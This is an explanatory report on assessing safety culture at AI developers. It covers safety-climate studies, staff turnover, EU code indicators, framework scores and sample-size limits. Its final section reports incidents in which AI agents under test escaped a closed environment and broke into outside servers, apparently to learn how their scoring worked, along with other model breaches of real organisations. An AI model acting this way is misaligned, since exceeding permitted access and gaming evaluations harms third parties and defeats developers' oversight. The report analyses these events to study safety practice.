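Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, measured both levels in the same workplaces by surveying 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized factories. Each worker answered 27 questions about top managers and 27 about their direct superior. Many of the questions overlapped, so the researchers scored only 16 from each set. They collected the anonymous forms themselves, and 88 per cent of workers took part. Members of the same group mostly agreed with each other (median agreement index 0.80).

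Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random moments and recorded the share of observed behaviour that was safe. A senior inspector also audited each factory for hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances. The outcomes therefore did not depend on workers' own reports, a clear advantage over most studies of safety behaviour.

The table shows how the two climate scores correlated with the two outcomes.

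| | Inspector's audit of the factory | Safe behaviour in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Score for top managers | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Score for the direct superior | 0.20 | 0.38 |

This pattern makes sense because top managers decide whether to buy a guard for a machine, while the supervisor decides what happens when someone takes the guard off to work faster. Once Zohar and Luria took the supervisor's score into account, the score for top managers no longer predicted behaviour. They concluded that company policy affects behaviour only through the supervisor. The data fit this, but workers took the survey only once, so it's also possible that supervisors get better marks because their groups already work safely.

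The two climate scores correlated at 0.41, so factories with well-rated top managers often had well-rated supervisors too, but there were many exceptions. Within a typical factory, the standard deviation of the group scores was 0.60 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a company has 500 groups with the same spread and an average of 4.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 24 groups would score below 3. The company average would not show which ones, and this would be a serious problem if one of them was the team that decides whether a rocket is ready to fly.

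### How a policy changes on its way down

Written procedures never cover every situation, and speed often conflicts with safety, so supervisors have to choose between the two. If a supervisor tells workers to skip a check whenever production falls behind, they learn that speed comes first, whatever the policy says. In an earlier study of army units, Zohar and Luria found that safety climate was better where commanders more often chose safety over the mission when the two conflicted. Soldiers agreed more about the climate where the commander's choices were consistent.

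Supervisors also have more chances to reward and punish than the company does. Company appraisals and pay rises come perhaps once a year, and their link to any particular decision is uncertain. A supervisor can praise someone, criticise them or give them a bad shift on the day they make the decision. People tend to give more weight to frequent, immediate consequences, which may be why supervisors' daily choices predict behaviour better than company policy does.

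Several layers of managers can change a policy without anyone deciding to. At the rocket company, the chief executive might announce that no rocket flies until every doubt is resolved. The head of operations agrees but has launch dates to meet, and so tells managers to resolve all doubts before the launch window opens. The launch manager asks for doubts by Thursday. A supervisor who got into trouble over a late doubt tells her engineers to bring her only what they can prove. Everyone in this chain could honestly say they support the policy, but an engineer who has a vague worry on Friday now keeps it to himself.

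Growth adds layers of management. If every manager supervises seven people, a company of 300 needs two layers of managers between the chief executive and the most junior staff, and a company of 5,300 needs four. Zohar and Luria tested only two levels, but they suggest also asking supervisors about the managers above them. If supervisors rate middle managers highly but workers rate supervisors poorly, an assessor has reason to look at the supervisors.

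Supervisors can also be stricter than their company. Zohar and Luria report that, among groups whose safety climate differed markedly from the company's, 84 per cent had a better climate. They suggest that top managers tolerate extra caution more readily than extra speed, at least while the caution costs the company little. But the 84 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with their average scores, which were lower for direct superiors (3.37) than for top managers (3.69). It is therefore weak evidence that supervisors are usually more cautious than their company.

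### Subcultures on offshore platforms

Staff on a single site can differ as much as staff in different parts of a company. Mearns, Flin and colleagues (1998) surveyed 722 workers on oil and gas installations in British waters for *Measuring safety climate on offshore installations*. Most felt safe, were satisfied with safety measures and reported taking few risks, but their attitudes to safety varied much more. The researchers saw signs of fragmented subcultures, which depended mainly on workers' seniority, occupation, age and shift, and on whether they had been in an accident.

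Only 33 per cent of the workers replied, so the true mix of attitudes may be different. But a low response rate does not easily explain why those who replied agreed about some things and not others. Adams (2024) studied a single drilling platform in *Acknowledging multiple ‘masculine’ organizational identities* and also argued that researchers should think of several safety cultures rather than one.

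Contractors divide a shared culture further. James's *To explore and critically analyse the relationship between a worksite's perceived safety* (2023) surveyed three British offshore worksites, which involved eight organisations. McIlroy, writing about the North Sea industry since the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, warns of problems when two companies with differently developed safety cultures work together. A driller may have one employer's rule about stopping work and a supervisor from another employer.

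Separate results for each kind of worker would be more informative, but a minimum group size, such as the FAA's eight people, limits how finely an organisation can divide its results. Suppose 400 workers reply to a survey, and the organisers sort them by four ranks, five occupations, two shifts and three employers. This makes 120 categories with an average of about three people in each, too few to publish. The organisers can still publish separate breakdowns by rank and by employer, but a problem confined to one contractor's night shift might not show up in either.

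### How many of the staff are new

Suppose a company starts the year with N people. A fraction q of them leave, so N × (1 − q) remain. If the total headcount multiplies by G over the year, the company ends it with N × G people, and

share of newcomers = 1 − (1 − q) / G

| Growth over the year (G) | Newcomers if 10% leave | Newcomers if 20% leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 47% |
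| 2 | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% |

Departures matter a lot at a company that is barely growing and very little at one that triples in size. Growth also changes whom new staff can learn from. When 14 per cent of staff are new, there are about six experienced colleagues for each newcomer, but when 70 per cent are new, there are more than two newcomers for each person who was there a year ago. New staff learn a culture largely by watching others, and at the faster-growing company most of the people they can watch are also new.

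This can make a comparison between two years' surveys badly misleading. Suppose the rocket company's engineers gave an average of 4.0 last year, and the company then dismissed someone for stopping a launch. The engineers who saw this now give 3.6, while newcomers, who haven't heard about it, give 4.4. If 14 per cent of the engineers are new, the average falls to 3.71. If 70 per cent are new, it rises to 4.16, and managers may wrongly conclude that the culture has improved.

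The score can also change when nobody changes their mind. If the overall average is 4.0 and the tenth of the staff who leave had given an average of 2.0, the average among those who stay is 4.22. Newcomers from companies with stricter standards might give lower scores, which would look like a decline. To distinguish these effects, organisers can ask people roughly when they joined and report newcomers' scores separately. They can then compare this year's newcomers with last year's, and ask people who are leaving the same questions.

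### Headcounts at AI developers

AI developers have been growing at rates near the bottom of that table. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information. In November 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year and had then slowed hiring to maintain quality, according to Contrary Research. The slowdown did not last. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts the headcount at about 2,300 at the end of 2025, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites regulatory filings that give about 5,300 for September 2026.

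OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023. By March 2026 it had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*. The report relied on two people familiar with the plans. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

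TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives retention figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 per cent were still there two years later, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. That means about 11 per cent left Anthropic each year and about 18 per cent left OpenAI. The estimates below assume that these rates still hold.

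| | Headcount at start | Headcount at end | G | Estimated newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 300 | 950 | 3.2 | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | just under 1,000 | 2,300 | 2.3 | 61% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | 2,300 | 5,300 | 2.3 | 60% |
| OpenAI, March to December 2026 (plan) | 4,500 | 8,000 | 1.8 | 52% |

Even if nobody had left Anthropic since the end of 2024, more than 80 per cent of its staff in September 2026 would have joined after that date. Recent hires may leave at different rates from early staff, but this would not change that share much. Surveys of Anthropic's staff in 2024 and 2026 would therefore mostly cover different people.

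The mix of staff has also changed, though less dramatically. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* describes a report in which the company found that its share of technical staff fell from 61 to 56 per cent in a year as sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. If technical staff gave an average of 3.8 in a climate survey and everyone else gave 4.4, this shift would raise the company's score by only 0.03, a much smaller problem for the comparison than the arrival of so many newcomers.

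The same report found that by August 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working about six times as many hours as the employees directing them. A staff survey does not cover those hours, so an assessor would have to look at what employees tell the agents to do and how carefully they check the results. AI may also change how newcomers pick up the culture. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that people now ask Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and some reported less mentoring as a result. A new engineer who asks Claude a technical question may get a good answer, but will not see how an experienced colleague reacts to a doubt about a launch.

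### Strain inside Anthropic

When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, its president, Daniela Amodei, stressed its "safety-first" culture. Nine days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported in Fortune that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early employees had come from the AI safety community. Now that it had more than 5,000 staff, some people questioned whether the culture could survive the stock market listing.

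A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, and that "we remain true to our vision". Dario Amodei has been more open about the difficulty. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* quotes him as calling the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe.

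Fortune's account of the strain relies on three former employees and two people familiar with the company, which is very few for a workforce of this size. People who have left may also be more critical than those who stayed. Their account is plausible, since few cultures would stay the same while hiring at this rate, but it doesn't show how much changed or whether the change led anyone to take more risks. The spokesperson's reply is a declared value, so it can't settle the question either.

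Anthropic tries to hire people who share its priorities. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, it asks applicants how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Applicants can probably guess the right answer. An anonymous survey asking staff the same question a year later would reveal more, particularly now that Mint's figures suggest 96 per cent of them hold shares worth more than $1 million. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that such sums could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission.

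Losing some of a shared culture might even help. In NDTV's opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, former employees say it was hard to contradict the company's view of existential risk when talking to colleagues. If they are right, high agreement in a survey of the early staff could have meant that people were reluctant to disagree. The researchers who studied high-reliability organisations thought that having people from different backgrounds was an advantage, and newcomers from aviation or banking may notice things that the founders' friends do not.

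### What a larger organisation can do better

A company of 300 that assigns 1 per cent of its jobs to independent safety review has three reviewers, and a company of 5,300 has 53. The larger company can employ specialists, appoint auditors who don't report to the people they audit, and cover for staff who are ill. An AI developer may not use its size this way, and outsiders can only estimate how many of its staff work on safety.

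Some evidence suggests that formal methods help. In the 36 factories that Zohar and Luria studied, formalised and repetitive work correlated with better ratings for top managers (0.58) and better results in the inspector's audit (0.42). Formal rules leave supervisors less room to put speed first. Climate also varied a little less between groups in the more formalised factories (−0.24). Zohar and Luria report this last correlation as statistically significant, but with so few factories it could easily be chance.

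The survey covered only about 110 workers per factory, so the study shows the possible effects of formal rules rather than those of size. It measured formalisation with statements such as "There is only one way to do my work", which few people who train frontier AI models would agree with. Their research is hard to reduce to a procedure, but the steps before a release are easier to standardise, including which tests a model must pass and who must sign the results.

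In *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments*, Mearns, Whitaker and Flin looked at formal practices more directly by asking senior managers on offshore installations how they managed safety and comparing the answers with accident figures. Installations that did better on some of these practices had fewer accidents. But only eight installations supplied this information in each year, and the managers were describing their own work.

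Formal systems also have to reach the people they are meant for, which Boeing's safety culture programme often failed to do. In a fast-growing company, checks may also not grow as fast as the work. If an AI developer releases three times as many models as last year and still has ten reviewers, each reviewer has a third as much time for each release, even if the procedures have not changed.

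## What outsiders can score at AI developers

Outsiders need an AI developer's permission to survey its staff or read its log of concerns, so they mostly score what developers publish. These scores help readers compare developers' promises, but they are weak evidence of how a developer weighs safety against a launch date.

### The EU's seven indicators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly a large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise in Measure 8.3 to promote a "healthy risk culture". Risk culture is a banking term for the part of a culture that governs how staff treat risk.

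The measure lists seven example indicators, paraphrased in the first column below. Two of them mention the developer's safety framework, which is its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The code doesn't specify what evidence would show that a developer meets the indicators, so the other columns list possible evidence, who holds it, and how a developer could game it.

| Indicator | Evidence | Who holds it | How to game it |
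|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | Randomly chosen staff can explain what the framework requires of them | Staff | Send everyone a video and count the views |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Minutes of release meetings, with objections and what followed | Managers and the people who objected | Record easy objections and settle hard ones in private |
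| Incentives and independence discourage risk assessors from taking excessive risks | Pay plans, equity terms and reporting lines | Board and personnel department | Give assessors a separate manager but the same stake in a launch |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Questionnaire, response rate and results by type of job | Developer or its survey contractor | Survey everyone and report one average |
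| Staff use internal reporting channels, and managers act on reports | Each report, the time taken and what changed | Whoever runs the channel | Encourage trivial reports and close difficult ones early |
| Workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year and can easily find it | The policy and the yearly notice | Developer, and the public if it publishes the policy | Publish a good policy and ignore it |
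| Nobody retaliates against people who inform the authorities | The later careers of those people | Personnel department and the people themselves | Hold back a promotion instead of dismissing someone |

The indicators have no pass marks. They are only examples, and the list ends with "and/or", so a signatory could show some and ignore the rest.

The survey indicator comes closest to measuring safety climate, but the code doesn't set a response rate or specify who should take part. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, of whom 500 train and test models. If 60 per cent of those 500 are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, and 95 per cent of everyone else is, the developer can truthfully report 91.5 per cent. The part about understanding the framework is harder to fake, because a survey can ask questions with right answers, such as "Who decides whether to release a model that passes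 this threshold?", instead of asking staff whether they understand the framework.

A count of internal reports is as ambiguous at an AI developer as in a hospital, so what managers did about each report is better evidence.

The indicator on retaliation covers information about systemic risks that a person has reasonable grounds to believe, even if the developer has broken no law. This is wider than the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects reports of breaches, but the indicator is only an example in a voluntary code, so employees can't enforce it in court. Retaliation is also hard to detect from numbers. Suppose 12 people have taken concerns to a regulator and two of them lose their jobs within a year. If 5 per cent of all staff lose their jobs in a typical year, two or more of the 12 would lose theirs by chance about 12 per cent of the time, so an investigator would have to look at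 the individual cases.

Another part of the chapter, Measure 8.1, is easier to check. Under it, larger developers should have an executive who monitors systemic risk and does not also run research or product development. An organisation chart would show whether a developer has such an executive, but not whether the other executives listen to her.

### Who has signed, and who sees the results

The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The Safety and Security Chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, so many of the 21 probably have no duties under it.

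Signatories have to keep track of their risk management processes and key decisions, and show them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if it asks. They have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on each model, and only where necessary for managing systemic risk. These summaries don't have to cover culture. No developer appears to have published staff survey results or figures on its reporting channels under Measure 8.3.

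Confidentiality may make developers more frank with the AI Office, as it may for US nuclear plants when the industry's own safety body inspects them. But the arrangement works only if the office asks for the evidence and has people who can interpret it. When the Commission published the code, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged it to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

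### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has scored the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest possible standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

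The scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the 12 frameworks would score only 54 per cent. That is three times the median, so most of the companies could raise their scores a great deal by making commitments that competitors have already made.

Three of the 65 criteria concern culture. They cover the tone leaders set, risk culture in daily work, and how far the company protects people who speak up.

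| | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Average for culture | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 33% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% | 24% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% | 18% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 18% |
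| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% | 16% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% | 8% |

Culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the overall score. Culture therefore counts for 2.5 per cent of the overall score, and xAI's 58 per cent for culture adds only about 1.5 points to it.

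xAI came second for culture, and its 50 per cent for risk culture shows how misleading such a score can be. The company earned it with a line in its framework that it may survey employees for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI". This could be a useful forecasting exercise, but it isn't a culture survey. It would ask an engineer when models will be able to design a virus, for example, rather than whether she could delay a release. Someone who saw only the score might assume that xAI measures how safe its staff feel about speaking up.

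Anthropic scored 50 per cent on the same criterion for compulsory training in information security. NVIDIA scored 75 per cent for promising safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and attention to risk in daily work. These practices are closer to the habits of high-reliability organisations, but Stelling and colleagues checked only that NVIDIA had written them down. xAI scored 50 per cent for tone partly because of its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security", which is only a declared value.

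The scores for speaking up are based on more specific promises. Anthropic promises to let staff report breaches of its framework anonymously to the officer responsible for it, to protect them from retaliation, and to send complaints about that officer to the board. It also promises not to bind current or former staff to non-disparagement agreements that could discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. If Anthropic broke this last promise, a former employee could prove it by producing the agreement.

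Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong practices but a short framework may score too low, and that one that breaks detailed promises may score too high. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual evaluation report, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

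One researcher scored the governance criteria, two others reviewed the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. So the study can't show how often independent assessors would agree. It publishes the quotation and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can see why xAI scored 50 per cent.

### Why xAI also received an F

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave xAI an F for governance and accountability. The institute is a US non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. It collected evidence on nine companies and asked seven outside experts to grade them, though not every expert graded every subject.

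| | SaferAI: culture | SaferAI: all governance | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 20% | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 12% | C− |
| Meta | 3% | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 58% | 16% | F |

The culture scores and the institute's grades put four of the five companies in the same order, but xAI is second on one and last on the other. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.4 with xAI and 1 without it. With so few companies, a single one can change the result this much.

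Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation graded. SaferAI scored the text of the framework that xAI released in August 2025. The institute used evidence up to 3 June 2026, including news reports and the company's record. Its governance grade covers four things:

- whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit
- how much of its whistleblowing policy it makes public
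- how good that policy is
- whether staff seem able to report concerns safely, judging by leaders' behaviour, past incidents and evidence from third parties

The institute also sent companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, although it had for earlier editions, and its grade may partly reflect the missing answers. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

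Including the company's record makes the grade more relevant to culture. For instance, Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. An empty record is ambiguous. For the lowest-scoring companies, some reviewers found little to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation.

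Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that they split between A and F. The institute warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already stressed the gap between published governance frameworks and what companies do.

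### Frameworks that changed

SaferAI released ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In a later study, Stelling and colleagues rescored frameworks that changed while the study was under way. xAI's August 2025 version often replaced the February version's "would" with "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk its model would add to what competitors' models already posed. Both companies lost points for these changes.

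Anthropic's score is out of date because it rests on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3, released in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic would now consider a pause based partly on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises to pause.

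A promise to pause concerns what a developer will do when safety conflicts with competition, so it is more relevant to safety culture than a course on information security. Yet SaferAI counts it under risk analysis and gives it 3.25 per cent of the total score. Anthropic had scored 50 per cent on that criterion. If the new version scored zero, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about 1.6 points, from 34 to around 32 per cent, and a reader who followed only the total would hardly notice the change.

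It is less clear what the change shows about Anthropic's culture. The company may have become less willing to fall behind competitors for the sake of safety, or it may have admitted that it would never have paused alone. Such an admission would make its declared values more accurate without changing its behaviour. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Signatories to the EU's chapter now promise to record how and why they change their frameworks.

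The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks by June 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July. The 2025 study's scores are therefore best read as a record of what the companies promised at the time.

### Counting safety staff

Outsiders can also estimate how many people developers employ to work on safety. For a 2026 article that Mint republished, a Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to count safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4 per cent of the more than 11,000 employees.

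The firm generously counted people on temporary fellowships and outsiders who look for security flaws for rewards, but it probably missed staff whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to give their own figures, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams.

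This objection is reasonable. If the other roughly 10,600 employees spent an average of 5 per cent of their time on safety, their work would equal that of about 530 full-time staff, more than Glass.ai found. A small team can also achieve a lot. According to the column, about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. But the argument is convenient for Anthropic, since nobody outside a company can check how much of a product engineer's week goes on safety.

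A better figure would use the same definition at every company and separate staff who can delay a release from those who only advise. It should also include computing power, which safety researchers need for their experiments. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023 but disbanded the team within a year. In Measure 8.2, signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee whether risk staff have enough people, money, information and computing power, so the AI Office could ask for these figures. Even accurate figures would measure only resources, and a developer can employ many safety researchers and still ignore their advice.

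### Proposals for independent assessments

Several researchers want assessors to go inside AI developers. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that their risks are acceptably low before they proceed. As part of that case, a developer could provide evidence of its safety culture or get a high enough score from independent assessors. They base this proposal on the IAEA's assessments of nuclear plants.

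Such visits would produce much better evidence than reading frameworks. But nobody has established what counts as a "sufficiently high" score, even in nuclear power. If a developer needed a certain score to release a model, its managers would also have a strong reason to coach staff before the assessors arrived. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring developers to undergo the assessment and publish a response to each finding, without setting a pass mark.

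*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors ask whether a developer actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents, not only whether it has safety policies. It refers to a scale that runs from "pathological" cultures, which deny problems and blame people for them, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive ones to "generative" cultures. These labels give auditors a common vocabulary, but two auditors may disagree about where bureaucratic ends and proactive begins. The paper also notes that too few organisations are qualified to audit frontier developers, though it expects demand to create more.

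David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that audits can do much where people don't care about safety, because staff will treat them as a formality. He argues that other industries build their safety cultures around routines such as checklists and drills for familiar hazards. The worst risks from AI, by contrast, are rare, lie mostly in the future and fall largely on people other than the developers, and experts don't agree on what they are. He suggests that regular attempts to make models misbehave, along with audits and analysis of future risks, could become the routines that AI developers lack.

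If Manheim is right, an audit of a developer with a poor culture may change little inside the company. It could still be worth doing because it would inform outsiders, which he counts as a benefit. Nuclear operators agree that they must prevent a meltdown, but two AI engineers may both put safety first and mean different things by it. Because of this disagreement, which Manheim also points out, assessors would get clearer answers by asking about specific risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

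### Why ten developers are too few

Even with full access, researchers could not easily find out whether culture scores predict anything at AI developers. The number of organisations that a study needs to detect a correlation of size r is roughly

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))²

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard of statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation if it exists (the test's power). The inverse hyperbolic tangent, arctanh, converts the correlation to a scale on which its margin of error depends only on the number of organisations. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 organisations.

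The experts who led drafting of the EU's chapter assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 providers. The table shows the smallest correlation that a study of each size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting.

| Number of developers | Smallest correlation that researchers could reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.67 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

In other industries, safety climate scores correlate with later injuries at about −0.22 on average, and a study would need about 160 developers to detect a correlation of that size. With ten developers and a true correlation of 0.3, a study would have about a one in eight chance of a statistically significant result. A significant result would also overstate the correlation, because with ten developers only a correlation above 0.63 counts as significant, which is more than twice the true figure.

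Repeating the survey every year would add less evidence than the number of results suggests. Ten developers over five years give 50 pairs of scores and outcomes, but a company's results in one year resemble its results in the next, so the pairs are worth far fewer than 50 independent observations. The sample could also grow, since more companies may come under the EU's rules. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's threshold for computing power within a few years unless the Commission changed it. But a study that included many less advanced developers would reveal less about the few at the frontier.

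Researchers would also need an outcome to predict. Incidents are the obvious choice, and several occurred in 2026, but more of them may be discovered or reported where the culture is better, as with drug errors in hospitals.

This problem affects claims about what a score predicts. An assessor can still establish that a developer broke a promise or punished someone for speaking up, since one well-documented case is enough.

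### Comparing teams inside a company

Researchers could get a bigger sample by comparing teams within a large developer. If a developer had 40 teams that train, test or release models, researchers could survey each team and then compare its score with counts from the next six months, such as the number of overdue safety fixes or of problems that the team missed and outside testers found. That sample would let them reliably detect a correlation of about 0.43.

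If five developers used the same survey questions, they could provide data on 200 teams. Researchers would compare each team with its own company's average, so that differences between companies did not distort the result. They could then detect a correlation of about 0.20, which would be enough to find a link as strong as the one in other industries. US nuclear operators already pool their surveys through an industry-run body, and AI developers could do the same.

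Staff would need good protection. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a pilot study of cybersecurity culture at an industrial company, promised participants that nobody would link their answers to their units in any evaluation. The promise probably made people franker, but it meant the company could not use the answers to identify units that needed help. An outside contractor could instead keep the results for each team and give the developers only the overall correlation.

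Teams also do different work. A group that tests whether models can help with biological weapons will find more serious problems than one that speeds up a chatbot, regardless of culture, so researchers should compare teams with similar jobs or track each team over time.

Comparing teams within a company could show whether a team's immediate manager affects how it handles problems, but not how much the chief executive matters, because every team has the same one. Senior executives usually make the final decision on a release. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

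## What incidents, staff accounts and inside access show about AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach let outsiders see how a developer behaves when something goes wrong, which they cannot learn from any published framework. Over the next four months, they also saw a critical resignation essay, a dispute over three dismissals, a state lawsuit, and the first agreements to let independent researchers work inside OpenAI.

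All of this is evidence about culture, but most of it has other explanations too. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on a ratio:

odds of a good culture afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the culture is good / chance of the evidence if it is poor)

If careful and careless companies would both apologise after a breach, the ratio is close to 1, and an apology reveals almost nothing.

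### How long the breaches went unnoticed

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages during OpenAI's test, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI's incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*.

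OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to discover its own part in it, and disclosed it one day later. The delay in discovering it is worrying, since hundreds of agents were active for more than two days and the victim went public first. OpenAI deserves credit for the quick disclosure, although the attack was already public and staying silent would have been risky.

Slow detection doesn't necessarily mean a poor culture. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI imagined that agents would behave this way, or perhaps engineers had asked for better monitoring and managers had put it off to meet a launch date. The dates would be the same in both cases, so an assessor would need to see what staff asked for before July and what answer they got.

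Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. At least three months passed between the earliest tests and the disclosure. Anthropic may not have checked the records until OpenAI's announcement, which would be a weakness in monitoring, or staff may have known earlier and kept quiet, which would be much worse.

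The companies' incidents may also share a cause. In a headline, the technology news site ITPro attributes the "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing firm, Irregular. If these developers had the same kind of accident because they used the same contractor, the accidents reveal little about how their cultures differ, though they might still show that none of the developers checked the contractor's work closely enough.

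### Whether OpenAI had a warning

California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This gave OpenAI a warning only if it knew about the incident before the breach, rather than finding out in the review that followed. To guard against hindsight bias, investigators should record when managers learned of each earlier event as well as when it happened.

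METR's investigation could not settle such questions. It dealt with how the agents behaved, not with what managers had known. The three investigators had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI in a separate case.)

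### What a count of 80 incidents means

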